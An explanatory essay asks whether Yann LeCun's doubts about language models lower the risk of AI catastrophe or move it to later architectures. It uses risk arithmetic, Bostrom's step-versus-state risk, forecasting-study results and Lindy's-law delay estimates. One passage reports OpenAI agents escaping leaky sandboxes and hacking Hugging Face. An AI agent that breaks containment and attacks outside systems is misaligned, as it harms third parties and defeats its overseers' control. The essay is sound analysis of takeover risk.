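# Do doubts about language models lower the risk of AI catastrophe or move it to later architectures?

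## What LeCun doubts and what he predicts

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into them, largely in the hope that better versions will match human intelligence, and some researchers fear that machines that intelligent could kill everyone. Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. He believes language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, and he does not worry about extinction. But he does expect human-level AI, possibly within about a decade, from a different design that his own company is developing. If he is right about language models, the danger from AI might shrink, or it might only come later and from other developers.

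A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks a probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

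Developers then usually train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. LeCun and Manyika (2026) use games as an example in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation. The reward in chess comes only at the end of the game, so the method has to work backwards to estimate how much each move contributed to the win or loss. The procedure is simpler for language models. The model produces many answers, people rate them, and training adjusts the parameters to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the answer is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a machine can check it, so people don't need to rate it.

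Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A very capable system can still be misaligned, for example if it has learned to collect high ratings rather than to help. In this debate, catastrophe means AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

### Why he thinks language models will fall short

LeCun thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence, however far companies scale or train them. He has two main reasons. Text conveys little about the physical world, because people write down only a narrow and abstract part of what they know, and predicting words is a different skill from predicting what an action will do. In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, Nam (2026) reports that LeCun said in Seoul that a system that acts needs "the ability to predict the consequences of its own actions"; otherwise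 nobody can be sure that it will act safely or finish the task. As evidence, he points out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car drives itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

He supports the first reason with arithmetic from a recent interview, reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and nearly all the text publicly available on the internet amounts to 20 to 30 trillion. At three bytes a token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second. The child has therefore taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. That is about as much data as the largest models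 get from text, which would take a person thousands of years to read.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Bytes measure storage, and each moment of vision is nearly a copy of the one before, whereas people write to pass on what they have already worked out. People blind from birth also develop ordinary human intelligence without any visual data, though this objection is weaker because LeCun counts touch and hearing as rich channels too. The comparison also applies only to models that learn from text alone, and LeCun himself describes today's models as good at capturing the knowledge in text, images and video (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He thinks they lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect, so his argument depends mostly on his second reason.

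The difficulty there is partly mathematical. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Most of the detail in a frame, such as the texture of a carpet or the faces in an audience, can't be predicted from what came before. LeCun told the AI for Good summit in July 2025 that he had worked on video prediction for almost 20 years and found that networks trained to predict every detail did not learn useful representations of the world (transcript in Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). Some developers cut video into small patches and treat these like words, but LeCun thinks this does not work very well either. His alternative is JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out the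 unpredictable detail. JEPA is one way to build a world model, a learned component that predicts how the state of the world will change, given an action.

He also objects that a language model uses the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. People think longer about harder questions, imagining possibilities and comparing them, which LeCun calls search. This objection was stronger against the first chatbots. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers does use more computation on a hard question, and developers can also have a model produce many candidate answers and a second network pick the best. LeCun concedes this in the conversation with Manyika, but calls it "a very primitive form" of search because it looks through strings of words instead of an abstract picture of the situation.

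LeCun's third complaint is about the cost of improving a model with answers written by experts. Training on their answers to common questions helps, but the supply of possible questions never ends. He says a system that had seemed very clever suddenly looks stupid when it gets a rare question.

The scope of LeCun's doubt depends on what counts as a language model. He says systems that search among candidate answers are "no longer pure LLMs". When his interviewer at the 2025 summit suggested that language models would never get there, he replied that "something will get there" and that the name would no longer fit by then. If every successful extension stops counting as a language model, no result could count against his claim, so testing it requires a fixed definition. Under the usual definition, a language model is still a language model after training on human feedback and on tasks with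 checkable answers, and a later architecture is a design that does not get its abilities mainly from predicting text.

LeCun's claims about the limits of language models vary in strength. In a May 2025 interview, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he ruled out reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". A laboratory that already adds reinforcement learning and search could accept that without changing course. In June 2026, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he said that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. His opponents reject this second claim, which is also the one that matters for the risk of catastrophe. He still calls language models useful, and superhuman at translation and some coding, and he expects later systems to keep them for turning thoughts into words.

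### What he predicts, and when

LeCun told Manyika that there is "no question in my mind" that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. His dislike of the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, can make him sound more sceptical than he is. "I hate that term", he said at Columbia University in October 2024, as Currin (2024) reported in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*. He objects to the word "general", arguing that human intelligence is specialised, that evolution fitted it to the tasks that kept the species alive, and that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. He prefers "advanced machine intelligence", meaning the kind of intelligence seen in animals and humans, not necessarily at the human level.

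LeCun has forecast dates for two developments, which reports often confuse. The first is a new paradigm, a design that would replace language models at the centre of AI systems. The second is human-level AI, which he expects later.

In October 2024, LeCun told *Shaastra*, a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, that if current theories work and no big obstacle turns up, researchers will know in "six-seven years" whether they are on a good path to animal-level intelligence (*The future of AI is not LLMs*, 2024). He added, "And then, if we are lucky, human-level intelligence within the decade." That decade could end in 2034, if it is counted from the interview, or around 2040, if it is counted from when researchers know they are on a good path.

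Three months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, LeCun said it was very likely that there would be "yet another AI revolution over the next three to five years", as quoted in AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). That would be between 2028 and 2030. After that revolution, he said, nobody "in their right mind" would use today's generative systems as the central component of an AI system. He said the new systems "may have some level of common sense" if his team's plan succeeded on the timetable it hoped for, but he did not promise human-level machines by then.

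At the July 2025 summit, LeCun said that machines that match or surpass people in nearly all domains may arrive "fairly soon, possibly within the next decade". Digital Watch's summary, printed above the transcript, gives this as "5-10 years", and that phrase has become associated with him. But he gave five years as a minimum for "at least being on a good path", and added, "It could be 10, it could be more. It's probably more".

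LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist when he said this. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years at the company. He left at the end of that year and co-founded AMI Labs, which develops world models and is named after his preferred term. He is its executive chairman.

The move did not shorten his forecasts. In a lecture on 1 April 2026, he said that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, "but not yet at human intelligence". His reason, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), was that in 70 years of AI research the work has always proved harder than researchers thought. A month later, the trade publication Capacity summarized an interview with him as meaning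 that human-level AI is not coming any time soon.

LeCun's statements are fairly consistent. He expects a new paradigm around 2028 to 2030, evidence of a good path in 2030 or 2031 if things go well, and human-level AI in the mid-2030s if they go very well, with a later date more likely. His estimate for the good path has slipped a little. In July 2025 he put it at least five years away, and in April 2026 still five years away at best. These are one researcher's estimates about his own programme, given without probabilities or a published method. They do show that he doesn't think human-level AI is impossible or a century away.

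### What he says about the danger

In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the article, the headline's "zero concerns" refers more narrowly to a series of incidents in which AI agents went out of control. In one of them, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the interview the same way. LeCun said the agents "are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed the people who had built the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

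Leaky sandboxes may well explain how the agents got out, but LeCun's remark about their instructions helps his case less than he supposes. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, so if they were doing what they had been asked, their instructions differed from what their developers intended, which is an alignment problem.

Eleven days after the interview appeared, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly repeats knowledge people have already gathered. He also said that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will appear overnight, and that with proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building jet aircraft. LeCun opposes slowing AI development,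 and he was responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose warnings about losing control of AI had led to talk of a slowdown.

Two years earlier, LeCun had given Shaastra two reasons for rejecting Hinton's view that machines may take over because they will be smarter. He said that language models lack the architecture that intelligent behaviour needs, and that smarter beings do not necessarily rule over less smart ones. Among people, he said, "it is not the smartest among us that is the chief". He also expects engineers to build safety conditions into the later systems, though he said in 2025 that how to design them is "not a solved problem".

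Two of these reasons, that present AI is too weak and that its architecture is the wrong one, are doubts about language models. They stop being reassuring once somebody builds the right architecture. The other reasons would have to hold for that architecture too.

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that employees of the two companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LeCun thinks these people are paranoid, but his own optimistic date for human-level AI is around 2035, only about five years later. On his account, researchers will at best be finding out by the end of the decade that they are on a good path, and human-level machines would follow some years after that. His doubts apply to language models, and he is trying to build AI with a different design.

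## Lower risk, later risk and different risk

If LeCun is right about language models, the risk of catastrophe could change in three ways. It becomes lower if AI is less likely ever to cause a catastrophe. It only comes later if a catastrophe is less likely by some date, such as 2036, but no less likely to happen eventually. It becomes different if it now depends on another design and on whoever builds that design, in which case it may be larger, smaller or the same size.

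People who claim AI is less dangerous than others fear often don't say whether they mean over the next ten years or over the whole future. Simple arithmetic helps distinguish the two.

### Adding up the risk

Call the probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe the eventual risk, R. It is a sum over the designs that might reach human level first:

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₀c₀

Here p₁ is the chance that a language model reaches human level before any other design, p₂ is the chance that a later architecture gets there first, and p₀ is the chance that nobody ever builds human-level AI. The three chances add up to 1. Each c is the chance of catastrophe in the corresponding case. A fuller version would split p₂c₂ into separate terms for world-model agents and each rival design.

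The number c₁ covers everything that happens after language models reach human level first, including a disaster that another design causes years later. The number c₀ need not be zero, because AI below human level could still do lasting damage. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes, which are large events caused by very advanced AI, with accumulative ones, in which harm builds up over time. The examples here set c₀ to zero because harm from weaker AI is a separate question.

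If LeCun's doubt is correct, p₁ falls to zero, and the probability it held must go to other outcomes. If all of it goes to later architectures, the eventual risk changes by the probability moved multiplied by c₂ − c₁, the difference in danger between later architectures and language models. A stronger doubt moves more probability, but whether the total risk rises or falls depends on which design is more dangerous.

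The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. In every row, language models carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if they reach human level first.

| Assumption about later designs | R before, if language models were certain to be first | R before, if they had a 70% chance | R if the doubt is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| They carry a 10% risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| They carry a 5% risk | 10% | 8.5% | 5% |
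| They carry a 20% risk | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| They carry a 10% risk, but if language models fail there is a one-in-five chance that nobody ever builds human-level AI | 10% | 9.4% | 8% |

If language models and later designs are equally dangerous, moving all the probability from one to the other doesn't change the total risk. The total falls if later designs are safer and rises if they are more dangerous. Someone who gave language models only a 70% chance of being first had already counted part of the risk from later designs, so the doubt changes that person's total less than if they had been certain.

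In the last row, the total risk falls even though later designs are no safer, because some of the probability has moved to p₀. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible, or that society will give up on it once language models disappoint, can argue for a lower risk on these grounds, but LeCun can't because he expects human-level AI.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) put numbers on a similar argument, assigning a probability to each premise of a complete argument for catastrophe. But a single number can hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that certainly has a star on one of its six sides and might have one on three others. One could reasonably answer one in six when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, but would count four sides out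 of six when asked whether a star could come up. Most of the uncertainty about AI likewise comes from ignorance rather than chance.

That applies strongly to c₂, because nobody has built a world-model agent of human ability. A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single number. If c₁ is 10% and c₂ could be anything from 5% to 20%, the doubt might lower the eventual risk by as much as 5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 10.

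The risk of catastrophe by a given date needs a separate calculation. Suppose that human-level AI is certain to arrive eventually, that it carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whatever its design, and that any catastrophe would follow soon after it arrives. Someone who expects language models to succeed might give a 90% chance of arrival by 2036, which makes the risk by then 90% of 10%, or 9%. If LeCun persuaded that person to lower the chance of arrival to 50%, the risk by 2036 would drop to 5%.

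The eventual risk is still 10%. Before the change of mind, only one of those ten percentage points lay after 2036, and now five of them do. It would be true to say that the risk by 2036 had nearly halved and equally true to say that the eventual risk had not moved. (The figures of 90% and 50% are again only illustrations, and how far the doubt should really shift the date is a harder question.)

### The missing premise

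The argument that people often draw from LeCun's doubt has these steps:

1. Language models will never reach human-level intelligence.
2. Only AI of at least human level could cause a catastrophe.
3. So language models will not cause a catastrophe.
4. So AI will probably not cause a catastrophe.

The reasoning is valid for language models. Someone might reject the claim that only human-level AI is dangerous, but if it is true and language models won't reach human level, they won't cause a catastrophe. The argument needs a further premise to rule out a catastrophe from other kinds of AI, namely that either nobody will build human-level AI in another way or whoever does will build it safely.

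LeCun is trying to build human-level AI with a different architecture, so his reassurance has to depend on that later design being safe. Some people would argue instead that nobody will succeed for a long time, but that would delay the risk without lowering it.

Steven Byrnes (2023) objected to this missing step in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. Byrnes, who works on the safety of agents that plan with a learned model of the world and learn from rewards, shares the doubt about language models. He used "LLM plateau-ist" for someone who thinks such models will stop improving before they become transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world. One question in the essay is whether the doubt proves that worry about extinction is wrong, and he answered "No no no, a million times no". He thought people who hold the doubt could feel confident that transformative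 AI was not imminent, but had little reason to be more confident that it would go well.

Byrnes added that he would be slightly less worried if he thought language models were sufficient. In terms of the sum, he believes c₂ is somewhat larger than c₁, so his doubt about language models slightly raises his estimate of the eventual risk. He does not argue for that comparison in detail, but his essay shows that someone can hold LeCun's view of language models and draw the opposite conclusion about danger.

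Byrnes gave two examples of writers who failed to separate "AI may kill everyone" from the claim that this AI will be a language model. Venkatesh Rao had argued in about 7,000 words that a language model trained on internet data won't become a powerful agent, though an AI trained with a robot body might. Byrnes doubts that a literal body is necessary, but he replied that if it is, people will sooner or later build AI with bodies, and we should discuss whether those systems are dangerous. Rao treated a different risk as a lower one and, according to Byrnes, stopped at the need for a body as if that settled the matter.

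The other example was Sarah Constantin's blog post *Why I am not an AI doomer*. According to Byrnes, Constantin agreed that artificial general intelligence is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making it value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She doubted only that this would happen soon and through larger language models. Her position is consistent, but the title is misleading because her premises still make catastrophe likely, though later. Byrnes said she should have chosen another title.

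Two essays and a remark that there were many more on social media aren't enough evidence to tell how common the confusion is. But three years later it was still common enough for Scott Alexander to answer a related argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). The argument is that language models can never be human-level AI, so the field needs a new paradigm, and human-level AI is therefore too far away to worry about. Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is necessary, but denies that it must be far away. If he is right, the need for a new paradigm may not delay the risk by much. Byrnes's objection would hold even if the delay were a century.

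Byrnes thinks people who fear AI have added to the confusion. When asked directly, many say there is a large chance, even 50% or more, that the dangerous system will be unlike a language model. Yet they talk and work as if it will certainly be one. His charitable explanation is that they focus on the language-model scenario because it is more urgent and easier to work on. Still, an audience that hears only about chatbots will naturally assume that a case against chatbots is a case against the fear. The fear predates the chatbots, and Carlsmith made his argument in the months before ChatGPT appeared. The objections and reframings he set out to address included a 2019 piece by Anthony Zador and LeCun.

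In June 2026 Byrnes added a correction to the top of his essay. He stood by the argument but regretted the word "plateau", because it suggested that language models would stop getting better. He compared them with chess engines such as Stockfish. Its 2026 version easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, but none of them will take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things but always remain bad at others that might be essential to transformative AI. This would be a plateau only in the sense that a chess engine would be stuck at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

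The correction makes the doubt harder to refute, because progress in mathematics or programming no longer counts against it unless the models also improve at whatever they are supposed to lack. A doubter therefore needs to name those abilities in advance. LeCun has named some, mainly predicting the consequences of actions in the physical world. The correction does not supply the missing premise, because one system's lack of an essential ability is not evidence about the safety of a system that has it.

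### Why delay alone does not help

A later risk would also be a lower one if the danger faded with time. Whether it does depends on whether it is a state risk or a step risk, a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence*. According to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows for as long as the condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year for it to happen. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and people face it once, when they make the move. The entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

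If the chance of disaster from a state risk is h each year, the chance of escaping it for t years is (1 − h)ᵗ, which shrinks as t grows. A step risk does not depend on t. For example, a 10% chance of catastrophe when people first build human-level AI is the same whether they build it in 2030 or 2060, unless something else changes in the meantime. According to the entry, there is therefore no presumption for or against delaying step risks.

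Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice of when to develop superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease. The disease could kill the patient on any day, and the risk adds up until it is treated. Surgery carries a much larger risk than any single day of waiting, but the patient faces it only once. Delay makes the operation safer only if something changes in the meantime, such as a more skilful surgeon becoming available, and the patient might die while waiting.

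If people build human-level AI after t years, the chance of coming through both dangers is (1 − h)ᵗ × (1 − c), where h is the yearly background risk and c is the risk of the step at that time. Suppose, for illustration, that the background risk is 0.1% a year and the step risk is 10%. Building the AI now gives a 90% chance of coming through, and waiting ten years with no improvement in safety gives 89.1%. If people use the ten years to reduce the step risk to 8%, the chance rises to 91.1%. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder with the same structure, in which the best time to go ahead is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of the background risk.

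McAleese (2022) made such a comparison with numerical estimates in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about 1 percentage point. For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, he used Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. On those figures, a year's delay removes far more risk than it adds if natural disasters are the only other danger. Human-made dangers such as engineered pandemics are larger and weaken the case for waiting.

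McAleese calls his figures very uncertain, and they are guesses, so the structure of his model matters more. In the model, the risk falls because researchers learn how to align AI, and he warns that experiments on the wrong architecture may be less relevant to the system that people eventually build. If LeCun is right, much of today's alignment research uses the wrong architecture. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a similar reason when he argued for delay in Axios' *First look* (2026), saying that it gives society more time to prepare and to solve problems. If the failure of language models caused a delay, people might or might not use the time that way.

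LeCun could object that progress will be gradual, with no single step, so the danger would be spread over years of use. Bostrom concedes that there may be no moment when anyone launches superintelligence, but he expects his reasoning to apply to gradual development too. Even if the danger is spread out, it begins only once systems are capable enough to cause it. A later start adds safe years beforehand but doesn't make the following years less dangerous.

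### What sceptical forecasters expect

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked people who doubt the danger about both near and distant dates. They brought together 22 people in April and May 2023, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events in many fields, and two experts on AI risk or related subjects. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31.

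The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, defines such a catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below 1 million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual meaning of catastrophe in the debate about LeCun, because it excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI.

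Over eight weeks, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

The two groups also largely agreed that somebody would build powerful AI, which the participants defined as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. In the terms of the sum, both groups thought p₀ was small. The sceptics' risk figure for 2100 was low because they thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society would keep AI under control. They also gave a 20.4% chance that somebody would develop powerful AI by 2100 but it would not be widely used,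 against 4% among the concerned.

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes. These were extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a severe fall in how people rate their own lives, whether through misaligned AI, accidents or human misuse. The medians were:

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
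| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(Medians of separate answers need not add up, which is why the sceptics' total is below the sum of the three periods.)

The two groups' risk estimates differ by 27 percentage points for the period before 2100, but by only 10 over the thousand years. The concerned group put nearly all of its risk in this century, while the sceptics put most of theirs later. The median date by which the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom (out of eleven) answered "never". Some participants did not regard such a change as bad. One sceptic said his view of the danger would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

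*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) concludes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. That is fair, but the sceptics and the concerned group agree partly because the question was broadened to include milder outcomes. The concerned group's estimate for extinction or collapse by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. With the milder outcomes added and the same deadline, it was less than five times as high. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that human misuse of AI would make life much worse by 2100. Some of the sceptics' 30% is therefore for disasters that don't count as catastrophes in LeCun's debate, so it can't be used as their estimate of the eventual risk of extinction. It does show that these sceptics could give a low estimate for this century and still worry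 considerably about later ones.

If companies' yearly investment in AI fell by 2030 to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, as might happen if language models disappointed their backers, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 would halve, from 0.1% to 0.05%. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that slower development would make the sceptics more confident that sufficiently dangerous AI would not arrive by then, though many of them expected it to arrive eventually.

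The study had eleven people on each side, chosen for their opinions, so it can't show what sceptics in general believe. Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3023, and the participants made their estimates in 2023, before several years of rapid progress. But some of the sceptics reasoned much as LeCun does. They thought fundamental breakthroughs were still necessary, and one wrote that "language models are just that: models of language". In follow-up interviews, two said they expected limited gains from reading text. They said they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do, which is the kind of AI LeCun is trying to build.

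## How long a delay the doubt implies

If LeCun is right about language models, the length of the delay depends on how much of today's technology developers will have to replace. People who say AI needs a new architecture can mean anything from adding one component to starting over.

### What counts as a new architecture

The mildest claim is that today's methods for building language models will not suffice. For example, developers usually freeze a model's parameters before they release it. Someone who thinks models need to keep learning after release doubts current methods but may not doubt language models as such. This claim implies little delay, because companies change their methods every couple of years. They introduced human feedback for chatbots in 2022 and long written-out reasoning in 2024.

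A bolder claim is that no transformer trained on text will reach human level on its own. The transformer, which dates from 2017, is the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. Even if the claim is true, a larger system that includes a language model could still reach that level. For example, the language model could propose plans in words, a separately trained world model could predict their results, and a search procedure could pick the best plan. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote in the discussion below Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that he expects any new paradigm to begin with a weak version, which developers might use together with language models. If so, the delay would last only until someone built a version of the missing part good enough to be worth adding to a language model.

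The strongest claim, which Byrnes holds, is that no system built around a language model will ever reach human-level intelligence. He thinks the learning algorithm of the human cortex is the essential part of human intelligence, and that the brain's other tricks are either useless to language models or already familiar to their developers. LeCun comes close to the same claim when he limits language models to turning thoughts into words. On this view, the successor can't borrow the abilities of language models, so it starts behind them and has to overtake them. Byrnes adds that it will struggle to attract money or attention until it does something they can't, so this claim implies the longest delay.

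### Turning the missing step into years

In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander denies that a new paradigm must be far off and estimates the wait from the size of the missing step. He arranges the landmark discoveries as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the language model in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long chains of reasoning in 2024. The size of the step depends on how far back in this tree human-level AI branches off, whereas two chatbots share a recent ancestor.

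Alexander expects the missing advance to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. He reads LeCun as saying that the field went wrong with the transformer and the language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, expects a mixture of deep learning and something else. The missing advance might then be about as large as the transformer or, in a more pessimistic sceptic's view, as large as deep learning itself.

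He converts this into a number of years using Lindy's law, which says that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, another of his essays, recommends the law as the default when a forecaster knows nothing about how the process works. For example, if a sign beside a geyser says that it last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be a strange coincidence for a visitor to have arrived in the week before the next eruption.

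The law follows from one assumption. Suppose that the whole interval between two advances lasts L years, and that we are looking at it from a random moment, a years after it began. The fraction that has already gone by, a/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. We will wait more than t further years only if L is greater than a + t, which means that the fraction gone by is less than a/(a + t). So:

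P(wait longer than t) = a/(a + t)

Setting this probability to one half gives a median wait of t = a. Setting it to three quarters gives t = a/3, so there is a 25% chance that the advance arrives within that time. In 2026, the transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning was sixteen.

| Last advance of the same size | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 10% chance of waiting more than |
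|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and for deep learning, and the rest of the table uses the same formula. He points out that people who believe in language models already expect to wait about three to five years for human-level AI. The delay is therefore the total wait minus the years they already expect. If they expect it in four years, a wait of nine years means a delay of five, and a wait of sixteen means a delay of twelve.

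Alexander's essay focuses on the early dates, but the formula also has a very long tail. For a step as large as the transformer, it gives a 27% chance that nobody takes it before 2050 and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81 years. The mean wait is infinite, so "on average" in Lindy's law can only refer to the median. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger can cite the tail as fairly as Alexander cites the 25% figure.

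The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The median wait in the table ranges from 2 to 59 years, and nobody can settle by measurement which row is right, because the size of an idea can't be judged before someone has had it. More than one advance may also be needed. If advances as large as the transformer come at random, at a steady but unknown rate, the chance of getting two within t years is the square of the chance of getting one. There is then a 25% chance that both arrive within 9 years, and the median wait rises to about 22 years.

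Lindy's law also assumes that the search carries on much as before. Alexander considers the objection that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and replies that fields tend to gain researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained them at an unprecedented rate, so he treats the formula as an upper bound. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows how badly the formula can fail when the method of search changes. At the start of 2025 the problem was 166 years old, and the formula would have given about a 1% chance of a proof within two years. A mathematician working with a language model proved it in November 2026. (One case picked after the event doesn't discredit the formula in general, which allows for surprises 1% of the time.)

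Alexander's second argument would make the delay much shorter still. New paradigms have tended to take over when an old one stopped turning extra computing power into better results. Language models haven't reached that point, so the big laboratories have no reason to take a risk on anything else. If language models do reach it, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try out existing proposals, after which progress would continue from where it left off. This works only if one of those proposals is right, and Byrnes doubts that any is. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex learns, and have built only toy simulations from them, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

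### Forecasts by people who hold the doubt

Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years", which from June 2025 means 2030 to 2050, and adds that nobody knows. To readers who find this too soon, he points out that language models went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was a marginal field in 2012. The successor to language models also wouldn't have to wait, as GPT-4 did, for people to build huge data centres or train a large pool of experts. To readers who find it too late, he answers that hard problems can stay unsolved for decades, and that the researchers he follows don't look close to a solution.

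Byrnes's forecast is narrower than Alexander's. Lindy's law puts only about 38% of the probability between 5 and 25 years from now, whether the missing step is as large as the transformer or as large as deep learning. It gives more weight than Byrnes does to a discovery in the next few years and to one after mid-century. Byrnes has studied the candidates, which gives him some reason to put less weight on an early discovery, but his reasons for putting less weight on a late one are weaker, and he concedes that it could take longer.

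A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that the success of language models is the only reason anyone expects human-level AI soon. Without it, the reader argued, there is no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within 5 or 10 years, since neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's main algorithm. Another commenter replied that computing power gives an independent reason. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime of learning. That much computation cost around $200,000 in 2025 and may cost $30,000 by 2030, so researchers can now afford many experiments on that scale. The first reader asked why one lifetime is the right yardstick, when evolution used vastly more computation to design the brain. The second commenter gave some weight to both and put the chance at about 20% within a decade if progress with language models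 fizzles out.

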